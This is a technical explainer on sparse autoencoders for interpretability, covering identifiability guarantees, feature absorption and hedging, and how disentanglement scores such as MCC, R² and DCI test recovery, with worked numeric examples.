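On Pythia-160M, the same full model had the lowest error but was less stable than the unmodified TopK SAE, with a dictionary MCC of 0.797 compared with 0.813. Its code overlap was 0.375, which means that two codes with 40 active features shared about 22 of them, compared with about 23 for TopK and 31 for signed codes alone. On DINOv2, an image model, the full model similarly reduced the squared error from 0.217 to 0.191 but also reduced the code overlap from 0.519 to 0.356.

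Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. The encoder achieved the lowest error, so they reason that it must be expressive enough and that different runs are probably stopping at different solutions. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations. A third possibility is that the activations are not sums of 40 atoms from a fixed set of 4,096. In that case, many dictionaries may fit about equally well, and better optimisation would not make the runs agree. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

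On real activations, orthogonal matching pursuit produced codes that agreed less between runs than the SAE's own codes did for every model, for example 0.398 against 0.631 with signed codes. This may be because a simple encoder responds smoothly to small differences between dictionaries, while a step-by-step search can choose a different atom early on, which changes its later choices. High code overlap can therefore reflect a shared limitation of the encoders and does not show that the codes are optimal.

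The changes had little effect on how well the features predicted known concepts. On a benchmark of such predictions for Pythia-160M, all four models had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Extreme sparsity and an unknown number of features

Two other guarantees concern whether an SAE recovers the true concept directions, assuming that activations are sums of those directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where concepts are extremely sparse, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the number of concepts is known.

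| Guarantee | Active concepts | Which combinations occur | Reconstruction error | Number of atoms | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | At most k | All k-sparse codes | Zero | The same in both runs | Two runs have the same dictionary and codes |
| Nelson and colleagues | k | For every atom, two supports that share only that atom | Below a very small limit | The same in both runs | Two runs have similar dictionaries and codes |
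| Cui and colleagues | One at a time, in the limit | Concepts are independent | As low as possible | Equal to the true number | The SAE learns the true dictionary |
| Chen and colleagues | At most a fixed small number | No two concepts often occur together | Zero | Unknown | A smallest dictionary is unique, and larger ones split its atoms |

Cui and colleagues consider an SAE that has no biases, shares weights between its encoder and decoder, and minimises only reconstruction error. Each concept is absent with probability S, independently of the others. As S approaches 1, almost every activation that contains any concept contains only one. Cui and colleagues prove that if no two true atoms have a positive inner product, the true dictionary minimises the error, and they claim that no other dictionary of the same size does.

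Language models are far from meeting these conditions. If a model had 4,096 independent concepts, with 40 active on average, fewer than one activation in 10¹⁵ would contain at most one concept. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive inner product between any two. With 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 atoms.

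The uniqueness claim also fails for a ReLU encoder. Suppose the true dictionary has four atoms, which point along the positive and negative halves of the two axes in a plane. An SAE with all four atoms turned by 45 degrees also reconstructs every point exactly, so minimising reconstruction error cannot identify the true dictionary. The claim holds for a TopK encoder with k = 1, because a single atom must then reproduce every activation on a given line from the origin, so it has to point along that line.

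Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally fail when concepts are less sparse, and give examples in which features shrink or vanish. In one example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two atoms partly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second concept, originally the strongest, now looks weaker than the first. But this code is the sparsest one for the activation, and no other method could recover the original coefficients from the activation alone.

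Another example uses three atoms at 120 degrees with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from all three leaves the activation unchanged, so the activation doesn't determine the original coefficients. The sparsest non-negative code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), but the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it doesn't recover that code either. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the training objective to dimensions in which many concepts overlap, and report that this made features more interpretable.

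Chen and colleagues allow competing dictionaries to have different numbers of atoms. They call a dictionary identifiable if every other valid dictionary either has the same directions or splits some atoms into groups that each combine to give the original atom. A dictionary is valid if its codes are non-negative and have at most a fixed number of active concepts, its active coefficients are not too small on average, and its atoms are nearly perpendicular to each other. Also, when one concept is present, the fraction of cases in which any particular other concept is present must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts. For 4,096 concepts, this limit is 1/64.

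Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an identifiable dictionary exists, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. Low co-occurrence helps because the average of all activations containing one concept is then mostly that concept's atom. No other concept appears in those activations often enough to contribute much.

The definition allows splitting, but the conditions exclude its most obvious forms. Valid atoms have to be nearly perpendicular, which rules out splitting "tennis" into nearly parallel atoms for different contexts. The limit on co-occurrence rules out splitting "tennis" into two atoms that are always active together, and it also excludes any specific concept that always appears with a general one.

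Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm finds the atoms, which none of the other guarantees in the table establish. Their method adjusts each feature's bias so that the feature is active at a chosen rate. The theorem covers a simplified version in which biases are fixed, atoms are random Gaussian vectors, and features do not influence each other during training. If the SAE is wide enough and concepts are similar in frequency and strength, then for every concept, some feature aligns almost exactly with that concept's atom after a fixed number of steps.

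The width condition is demanding. If s concepts are active with equal strength and each feature is active on a fraction p of the data, the formula requires about n(1/p)ˢ features. For 384 concepts with three active at a time and p = 0.01, that is 384 million features. In experiments of this size, about 1,000 were enough. The proof leaves out an interaction between features that occurs in actual training. Chen and colleagues explain that once one feature has learned a concept, the reconstruction already includes it, so there is little pressure on other features to learn it again.

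The co-occurrence limit, by contrast, roughly matched the experiments. With 256 concepts in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, the share of recovered concepts fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

On activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method gave more consistent features across three seeds than a TopK SAE did. An SAE that penalized the sum of coefficients was also more consistent than the TopK SAE, and it beat the full method in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the 0.3% or 0.05% of features that were most strongly or most selectively active. Still, the results conflict with Song and colleagues' prediction, based on the round-trip argument, that fixing the number of active features is what makes an SAE consistent.

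## What sparse autoencoders learn when concepts are nested or correlated

Let "dog" and "labrador" be perpendicular atoms of length one, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose that labrador is active only when dog is. A text about another kind of dog gives the activation (1, 0), and a text about a labrador gives (1, 1). The true code of (1, 1) has two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. A single merged atom, (1, 1)/√2, reproduces this activation with one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary made of "dog" and the merged atom therefore reconstructs every activation exactly, with a lower sparsity penalty than the true dictionary.

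No other two-atom dictionary does as well as the merged one. If atoms have length one, the triangle inequality implies that the absolute coefficients of an exact code sum to at least the length of the activation, with equality only if every active atom lies along the activation. The merged dictionary has an atom along each of the two directions that occur, so it is the unique optimum for an exact fit without a bias vector. A perfect training run would therefore always learn the wrong dictionary, in which the "dog" feature is active for poodles and terriers but not for labradors.

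When concepts are nested, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may learn a feature for dogs that fails to activate on some breeds because the features for those breeds also encode "dog". Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a related phenomenon, an SAE divides one concept among several features, such as one for each breed of dog.

### Conditions for an optimal dictionary

Dorrell (2026) asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming how the data were generated, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The analysis leaves out the encoder and uses the best non-negative code for each activation. The objective is the mean squared error plus 2λ times the mean sum of the coefficients. At an optimum, no small change can produce a first-order decrease in this objective.

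For two features, the condition follows from one such change. Let A and B have coefficients a and b, and let θ be the angle between their atoms. Subtracting εb from a, where ε is small, and adding ε times atom A to atom B leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The mean of a falls by ε times the mean of b. Atom B is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, and rescaling it to length one multiplies the mean of b by that factor. The sum of the two means therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) times the mean of b, which is positive unless the atoms coincide.

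However, a cannot be negative. If B is ever active while A is inactive, every value of a has to rise by ε times the largest b that occurs without A. The bias vector can cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the penalty still increases. At an optimum, this increase must be at least as large as the saving. The opposite change, tilting B away from A, gives a lower limit, so

min b / mean b ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max b / mean b,

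where the minimum and maximum are taken over activations with A inactive, and the mean over all activations. The same must hold with A and B swapped.

Dorrell's general condition covers all features at once. Let m be the vector of mean coefficients, and let cos θ_A list the cosine similarity of atom A with every atom. If every feature is sometimes inactive, the condition is

−cos θ_A ∈ convex hull of {(z − m)/m : z_A = 0},

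with the division done entry by entry. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages.

If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B's coefficient b is zero whenever A is inactive, because every labrador is a dog. The upper limit on how far apart the two atoms can be is then zero, so the true dictionary could be a local optimum only if they coincided. Since the two atoms are different, it is not even a local optimum.

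Mutually exclusive concepts easily satisfy the condition. Suppose labrador and poodle are each active in 5% of activations, always with strength 1 and never together. When poodle is inactive, the labrador coefficient ranges from 0 to 20 times its mean. Since 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, any angle is allowed. Dorrell proves that any number of mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular atoms satisfy the general condition, as long as some activations belong to none of them. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting gives each breed its own feature, while absorption keeps "dog" for the breeds without their own feature.

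A dictionary can pass the test even when another dictionary achieves a lower objective. If labrador appears without dog even once at its usual strength, the true pair passes. But at λ = 0.1, the merged dictionary has an objective 0.107 lower than the true pair does for each text with both concepts, and 0.441 higher for each text with labrador alone. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower total objective if labrador occurs alone less than about a quarter as often as it occurs with dog.

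Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, about 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. If a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, its average coefficient on those tokens is 200 times its overall mean, so even a weak activation without the other feature would satisfy the upper limit.

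Dorrell found violations when applying the same SAE to other data. On layer 4, 146 pairs of features failed, all of them strict hierarchies. On French Wikipedia, a feature for foreign words in English text was active so often that some grammar features were never active without it. These tests covered only pairs and selected groups of features, and the theory does not include the constraints a real encoder adds.

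### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting

Suppose the strength of the labrador concept varies from text to text. The activations then point in many directions between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and by the triangle inequality, using a separate atom for each direction gives a lower sparsity penalty than combining atoms. Dorrell shows that, with no limit on width, one active feature per activation is enough to reach the global optimum. This requires one atom for each distinct ray from the bias vector to an activation more than λ away from it. As λ approaches zero, the best bias vector is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

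On cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 atoms used only four, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore stop, as stated in the ICML 2026 abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. But if few activations lie on the same ray, which seems likely for a language model, splitting continues until there is almost one atom per activation. Making an SAE wider does not bring it steadily closer to a true list of concepts.

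### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced the effect in a small simulation with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. One concept was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four atoms recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer concepts active only when the common one was, still 5% of the time. The rarer concept's atom became the sum of both concepts. The common concept's atom remained correct, but the encoder did not activate it when the rarer concept was present. The other two concepts were unaffected.

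For a language model, the team used the task of naming a word's first letter, which has known answers. They compared linear probes on Gemma-2-2B with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. No SAE matched the probes. In one SAE, a feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false positives or misses. The probe correctly classified the token "short", but this feature was inactive on it and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. That feature's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

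Removing the "short" feature changed the model's spelling answer much more than removing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe direction out of the feature's atom, removing the feature had no significant effect. The feature had been supplying the missing first-letter information, as the merged atom does for labradors.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which no first-letter feature activated. They counted a token as absorption only if one other feature was aligned with the probe and had a clearly dominant causal effect. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the probe's true positives. It misses cases in which several features share the causal effect or the main feature is only weakly active. Even so, absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public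 ones, and it increased with width and sparsity.

Splitting was often less harmful than absorption, where the exceptions are hard to predict from the main feature's label. For example, one SAE had one feature for tokens that start with "L" and another for tokens that start with "l", and using both recovered the general concept.

### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

A narrower SAE has fewer specific features to absorb a general one, but it still mixes concepts because doing so reduces reconstruction error. Suppose it has only one feature for both dog and labrador, and that 30% of activations contain dog alone and 10% contain both. Without a sparsity penalty, the best atom points 17 degrees away from dog, towards labrador. Its mean squared error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for the true dog atom.

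Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use these frequencies to show that the loss has a single minimum, which lies between the two concepts, and that a sparsity penalty does not move it. They call this feature hedging. It happens because reconstructing some of both concepts gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Consistent with this, Dorrell's analysis of reconstruction errors shows that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" atom cannot leave the whole labrador direction in the error, even if the two are perpendicular.

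Hedging needs only correlation, not a strict hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues trained one feature on two perpendicular concepts, with the first active 25% of the time:

| Second concept active when the first is present | Second concept active when the first is absent | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first concept alone |
| 20% | 0% | The first concept plus some of the second |
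| 20% | 10% | The same mixture with a weak penalty; the first concept alone with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first concept minus some of the second |

In the independent case, the bias vector still included the second concept, at a strength equal to its frequency of 0.2. When the concepts were correlated but not nested, an SAE with two features recovered both.

One test for hedging in language models added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it, while a copy without the new features was trained further on the same data. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, its atom should move along the new feature's direction. The test measured this movement and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the remaining movement was largest for SAEs with up to 4,096 features but was still above zero at 65,536. In one case,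 a new feature for web page style sheets took part of its direction from an older feature for the HTML attribute that links to them.

The random comparison may be too easy to beat, because atoms probably drift mostly in directions along which activations vary, and new atoms are likely to use the same directions. The positive values are good evidence of interaction between old and new features, but they do not measure how much of a concept is wrong.

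Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption. They add a reconstruction loss for the first few features, then for larger groups that include them. The first group has to reconstruct the activation without the later features, so those features can't make up for a general feature that fails to fire. But this group is in effect a narrow SAE, which leads to hedging. Absorption subtracts a child concept from its parent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weights of the losses to make the two effects cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave almost perfect features.

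The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used five nested groups and multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each step inward. With a factor of about 0.75, the SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several measures, including predicting labelled concepts from a few features. But another measure improved with larger factors. The right balance depends on the concepts involved, so no single set of weights can balance every hierarchy.

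### The wrong number of active features

Suppose that "doctor" and "hospital" are perpendicular concepts of equal strength, and that 10% of activations contain only doctor, 10% only hospital and 10% both. If a dictionary has two atoms but only one can be active at a time, the error is lowest when one atom matches its concept and the other is turned 32 degrees towards it. The mean squared error is then 0.038, compared with 0.100 when both atoms match their concepts. Turning either atom gives the same error, so there are two equally good dictionaries, and neither recovers both concepts.

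When two features can be active, the true dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does any pair of atoms whose positive combinations include both concepts. For example, the atoms can lie 10 degrees outside the true ones, one on either side. Every activation that contains a concept then needs two coefficients, whereas the true dictionary needs an average of 4/3. Among exact two-atom dictionaries, only the true one achieves that average.

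In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) conclude that an SAE mixes correlated concepts to improve reconstruction if its average number of active features is too low. If the number is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix concepts. Their method for estimating the right number works in their simulations. For language models, its estimate agrees with the number that gives the best predictions of labelled concepts. According to their results, most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

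The first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope fit this picture only loosely. F1 scores were highest with about 25 to 50 active features in layers 0 to 12, and with about 50 to 100 in later layers. SAEs with fewer active features tended to miss examples, while those with more tended to produce false positives. But the best number of active features varied by letter, so one number may not suit every concept.

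Using the right number of coefficients does not solve the problem of nested concepts. In the dog and labrador example, the true dictionary needs two coefficients for labradors and one for other dogs. The dog atom and any second atom between 45 and 180 degrees from it can reconstruct the same data with the same number of coefficients.

### Many solutions and incomplete optimisation

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute the failures of SAEs mainly to having too many possible solutions. Their theory also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together. Like Cui and colleagues, they assume that concepts are independent and almost never occur together. For an SAE without bias vectors, the reconstruction loss is then approximately

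Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖aᵢ − Dσ(Waᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is the true atom of concept i, and the weight Mᵢ depends on how often and how strongly the concept appears alone.

This problem is piecewise biconvex. Each piece is a set of values of W and D for which the same features respond to each concept. Within a piece, the reconstruction is linear in D when W is fixed and linear in W when D is fixed, so the loss is convex in either matrix separately, though not in both together.

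The loss has no sparsity penalty, so it is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each true atom. Many choices of W and D can do this. In one of the paper's examples, an SAE reached almost zero loss with four learned atoms that did not match the four true ones.

Training may also stop before reaching zero loss. Suppose there are two perpendicular concepts and two features. The first feature responds to both concepts and has decoder atom (½, ½), while the second is never active. The total loss is 1, and changing only the first feature's encoder or only its decoder cannot reduce it. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that such points are common. They need not be true local minima. In this example, turning the encoder and decoder together keeps the loss at 1 and leads to a feature that represents only one concept.

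The theory gives a weaker explanation of absorption than the sparsity penalty does. Tang and colleagues prove that if each feature can respond to all the children of one parent, at least one child can have its own feature instead. This shows that the pattern is possible, but not that training tends to produce it. Nested concepts also violate the independence assumption.

The paper introduces the Linear Representation Bench to test recovery. By default, it has 1,000 independent concepts in 768 dimensions. Each concept is active 1% of the time, so about ten are active together. The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some encoder and decoder vectors towards known concept directions. The table shows the share of true directions that closely match a learned encoder direction, for models with 16,000 features.

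| Model | Recovery without anchoring | Recovery with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.70% | 87.32% |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU SAE, which keeps coefficients above a threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Transcoder | 23.60% | 25.05% |
| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% |

The ReLU SAE had 2,787 active features on average without anchoring, so its failure may reflect only a poor choice of penalty. For the first three SAE types, further tests with 100 anchors at other levels of overlap between concepts gave gains of 1.4 to 6.0 percentage points. Roughly 1.5 points of the gain is automatic, because the anchors are true directions and these SAEs would have missed about 15 of the 100 without anchoring.

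Another test reports much larger gains for ReLU SAEs, including 85.5% recovery with 1,000 concepts, where the main test reports 0%. These figures can't be right as described, because the reported recovery with 800 concepts is 100% while the average best match is 0.436, and a match only counts as recovery if it exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.

Anchoring 30 class averages of CLIP image embeddings raised the TopK SAE's recovery of class averages from 0% to 24.13%. This is well above the 3% of classes used as anchors, but the averages may be similar enough for one feature to match several classes. The benchmark contains no nested or correlated concepts, so it cannot show whether anchoring reduces absorption or hedging.

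### Non-uniqueness and bias

A dictionary can be wrong because many dictionaries are equally good (non-uniqueness), because the best dictionary is not the true one (bias), or because training stopped too early.

| Case | Dictionaries that minimise the objective | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and labrador, with a penalty on the coefficients | One, with a merged atom | Bias |
| One feature for two correlated concepts | One, with a blended atom | Bias |
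| Doctor and hospital, with one active feature | Two, both with a blended atom | Bias and non-uniqueness |
| Doctor and hospital, with two active features | Infinitely many, including the true one | Non-uniqueness |
| Dog and labrador, with two active features and no penalty | Infinitely many, including the true one | Non-uniqueness |
| One feature for both concepts while another is unused | Not a minimum of the objective | Incomplete optimisation |

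Training with more random seeds helps most when optimisation is incomplete, because one can keep the run with the lowest loss. Tang and colleagues found that restarting unused features lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, although a lower loss does not prove better recovery. If the solution is not unique, different seeds may produce several dictionaries that fit, but the loss cannot be used to tell which is true. If the loss is biased towards a wrong dictionary, every run can produce that same dictionary, and more data only determines it more precisely.

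Making the best dictionary unique can introduce bias. When two features may be active, adding a sparsity penalty leaves a single best dictionary for dog and labrador, which is the one with the merged atom.

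## Disentanglement scores and the kind of recovery each one tests

To test whether an encoder has recovered the true factors, researchers run it on data whose factors they know and score how well its features match those factors, usually from 0 to 1. A score tests recovery up to an equivalence class if it equals 1 exactly when the features differ from the factors only by changes that the class permits.

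Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, published at major machine learning venues between 2020 and 2025. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two. These scores test for different kinds of recovery, as three small encoders can show. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and let the activation be x = (z₁, z₂), so the true atoms are the two axes.

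- The rescaled copy has the features 3z₂ and −2z₁.
- The rotation has the features (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which turn the factors by 45 degrees.
- The split code has the features max(z₁, 0), max(−z₁, 0) and z₂. An SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative has to split a signed factor in this way.

### Activation MCC

Activation MCC takes three steps. One first computes the correlation between every factor and every feature over a sample of inputs. One then assigns a different feature to each factor so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible. The score is the mean of the correlations in this matching:

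MCC = max over π of (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|,

where K is the number of factors, ẑ is the learned code, and π is the assignment. Twenty factors and twenty features allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

The rescaled copy scores 1 because each factor correlates perfectly with one feature and the matching undoes the change of order. In the rotation, every correlation has absolute value 0.707, so either assignment scores 0.707. In the split code, z₂ has a perfect match, while z₁ has a correlation of 0.894 with its positive half and −0.894 with its negative half. Only one half can be matched to z₁, so the score is (0.894 + 1)/2 = 0.947.

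The usual Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. A feature equal to z₁³ determines z₁ but has a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with it. Its Spearman correlation with z₁ is 1, because Spearman compares rankings and cubing preserves them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) and *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) use the Spearman version. According to Joshi and colleagues, the Pearson version targets recovery up to permutation and scaling, while the Spearman version also allows elementwise nonlinear changes.

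Changes to individual features must be invertible to leave MCC unaffected. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on nonlinear ICA, describes MCC as unaffected by changes to individual features and gives squared factors as an example. The example works for positive factors, though only the Spearman correlation is then exactly 1. It fails for z₁, which takes both signs and has zero Pearson and Spearman correlation with z₁².

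The matching is chosen to maximise the score, so a chance correlation can raise it. *ICE-BeeM* guards against this in its image experiments by choosing the matching on one half of the test data and computing the score on the other half. These data have no known factors, so it compares the codes from two training runs instead.

Some papers use the name MCC for a score without one-to-one matching. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the most correlated feature for each factor, so several factors can share one feature. If one feature is (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and the other is noise, both factors correlate most with the first feature, and the score is 0.707. The rotation gets the same score, even though it preserves all the information and this code does not. With one-to-one matching, one factor is paired with the noise, and the score falls to 0.354. The score without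 matching is never lower than the score with it, so scores from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

### Dictionary MCC

Dictionary MCC follows the same steps but compares atoms instead of activations. Song and colleagues define it for two dictionaries A and B as

MCC(A, B) = max over M of (1/n) Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖),

where the sum covers the matched pairs (i, j) in M, and n is here the size of the smaller dictionary. Dividing by the lengths removes differences of scale, and the absolute value removes differences of sign. The score therefore targets permutation and scaling. B can be the true dictionary, if there is one to compare with, or the dictionary from another training run.

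In the example, the rescaled copy has atoms along both axes and scores 1. The rotation's atoms are 45 degrees from the true ones, so it scores 0.707. The split code has the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of these match the true atoms exactly and the third goes unmatched, so the dictionary MCC is 1 even though the activation MCC is 0.947.

The score also does not depend on the encoder, so it can be almost perfect while the codes are much less accurate, as in the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues.

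### R² from a linear probe

R² measures how well a linear regression on the whole code predicts a factor. If ẑⱼ is here the prediction for zⱼ, then

R²ⱼ = 1 − E[(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²] / Var(zⱼ),

and the score is the average over factors, preferably on inputs that the regression was not fitted to. All three encoders score 1, because a linear map recovers both factors exactly from each of them. For the split code, for example, z₁ is the first feature minus the second.

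R² tests recovery up to an affine transformation, so linearly mixing the factors does not lower it, but transforming them nonlinearly does. For example, the code (z₁³, z₂³) keeps the factors in separate features but has an R² of 0.84.

Lachapelle and colleagues report the square root of R² alongside MCC because MCC can never exceed it. The regression can use every feature, so its prediction correlates with a factor at least as strongly as any single feature does. R² can be lower than MCC. For example, if each factor has one feature that correlates with it at 0.9, MCC is 0.9 but R² may be only 0.81.

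A gap between MCC and the square root of R² means that the code as a whole contains more linear information about the factors than the matched features do. In the experiment with 3D shapes, every method found a code linearly equivalent to the true factors, except at very large penalty strengths. R² alone would therefore not have shown the sparse method's advantage over ICA when the factors were strongly correlated.

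### DCI and the mutual information gap

A low MCC does not distinguish a feature that mixes factors from a factor spread over several features. In 2018, Eastwood and Williams introduced separate scores for these faults, disentanglement (D) for the first and completeness (C) for the second. They also introduced a third score, informativeness (I), for missing information.

DCI starts by training a probe to predict the K factors from the L features. The original version used either Lasso, a linear regression with a sparsity penalty, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. DCI then builds an L × K importance matrix from the probe. Its entry rᵢⱼ measures how much feature i contributes to predicting factor j, and each column sums to 1. For a linear probe on features of equal variance, the entries can be the probe's absolute weights, with each column divided by its sum.

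D uses the rows. Dividing row i by its sum gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and the feature's score is one minus their entropy:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A feature's score equals 1 if the feature matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall D averages these scores, weighting each feature by its share of total importance, so unused features do not count.

C does the same for the columns, which already sum to 1:

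Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ rᵢⱼ log_L rᵢⱼ.

A factor's completeness score equals 1 if the probe uses only one feature to predict that factor and 0 if it relies equally on all features. The overall completeness score, C, is the unweighted average over factors. The informativeness score, I, is one minus the probe's prediction loss, averaged over factors. The probe has to be flexible enough to extract whatever information the code contains.

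For the rotation, z₁ is the sum of the two features divided by √2, and z₂ is their difference divided by √2. All four importances are therefore ½, and D and C are both 0. For the split code, the importance matrix is

| Feature | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| max(z₁, 0) | ½ | 0 |
| max(−z₁, 0) | ½ | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 |

Every row has only one non-zero entry, so D = 1. The column for z₁ has entropy log₃ 2 = 0.631, so C₁ = 0.369 and the overall C is (0.369 + 1)/2 = 0.685. The scores for the three encoders are then as follows:

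| Encoder | Activation MCC | Dictionary MCC | R² | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Split code | 0.947 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.685 |

Absorption lowers both D and C. Suppose again that 30% of activations contain dog alone and 10% contain dog and labrador, and that the dictionary has a dog atom and a merged atom. The merged feature predicts both concepts, and predicting dog takes both features. With importances from a linear probe, D is 0.40 and C is 0.52. Activation MCC is still 0.90, because the merged feature matches labrador perfectly and the dog feature is active on most activations that contain dog.

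The logarithm in C has base L, so the same split gets a higher score in a wider code. In an SAE with 16,384 features, C is 0.93 if a concept is divided equally between two features and 0.76 if it is divided equally among ten. In a code with only two features, an equal division gives a C of 0. Mueller and colleagues interpret low completeness as feature splitting, but the same C means more splitting in a wider SAE.

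Their printed formula for D also doesn't divide each row by its sum. In a wide code, most entries of the importance matrix are tiny, and without this step tiny entries give a high score. For example, a feature with an importance of 0.001 for each of four concepts is completely unselective. The original formula gives it a D of 0, but the printed one gives about 0.98 with logarithms to base 4. The printed formula may only be shorthand, but a D computed from it would be a poor measure of selectivity.

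The mutual information gap (MIG) is a related score that needs no probe. For each factor, it subtracts the mutual information of the second most informative feature from that of the most informative one, and usually divides the difference by the factor's entropy. For z₁, the gap is zero in both the rotation and the split code, because two features are equally informative about it.

### Explicitness

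Two codes can contain the same information but differ in how hard it is to extract. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds an explicitness score (E) to measure this difference. It also reports size (S), the number of factors divided by the number of features.

To compute E, one trains a series of increasingly flexible probes and plots the loss of each against its capacity. For random forests, capacity can be the maximum tree depth. The area between this curve and the lowest loss the code allows is large if only flexible probes do well. E is 1 minus the ratio of this area to the area of a triangle. The triangle represents a loss that falls in a straight line from a baseline to the best possible value.

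For example, with three probes of capacities 1, 2 and 3, a baseline loss of 1 and a best possible loss of 0, the triangle has area 1.

| Losses at capacities 1, 2 and 3 | Area under the curve | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The area is measured from the lowest loss that this code allows, not from zero. A code of pure noise therefore has E = 1, because the simplest probe does as well as any other, so E is informative only alongside I.

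### What perfect scores guarantee

Eastwood and colleagues prove that if D = C = 1 and there are as many features as factors, the importance matrix has a single 1 in each row and column. D = 1 means that no feature serves two factors, and C = 1 means that no factor uses two features, so each feature matches exactly one factor. But the importances describe only the probe, which may predict the factors badly. Recovering the factors also requires I = 1, which makes each factor an exact function of its own feature.

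The class depends on the probe:

- D = C = I = 1 with a nonlinear probe implies recovery up to permutation and an elementwise change. The probe must be invertible and differentiable, and an importance must be zero exactly when the probe ignores the feature.
- I = E = 1 implies recovery up to an invertible linear map, if the simplest probe in the series is linear. E = 1 then means that the linear probe already achieves the lowest loss, and I = 1 means that this loss is zero.
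- D = C = I = E = 1 implies recovery up to permutation and sign. The linear probe makes each factor a multiple of one feature, and Eastwood and colleagues scale all variables to variance 1, which removes any other difference in scale.

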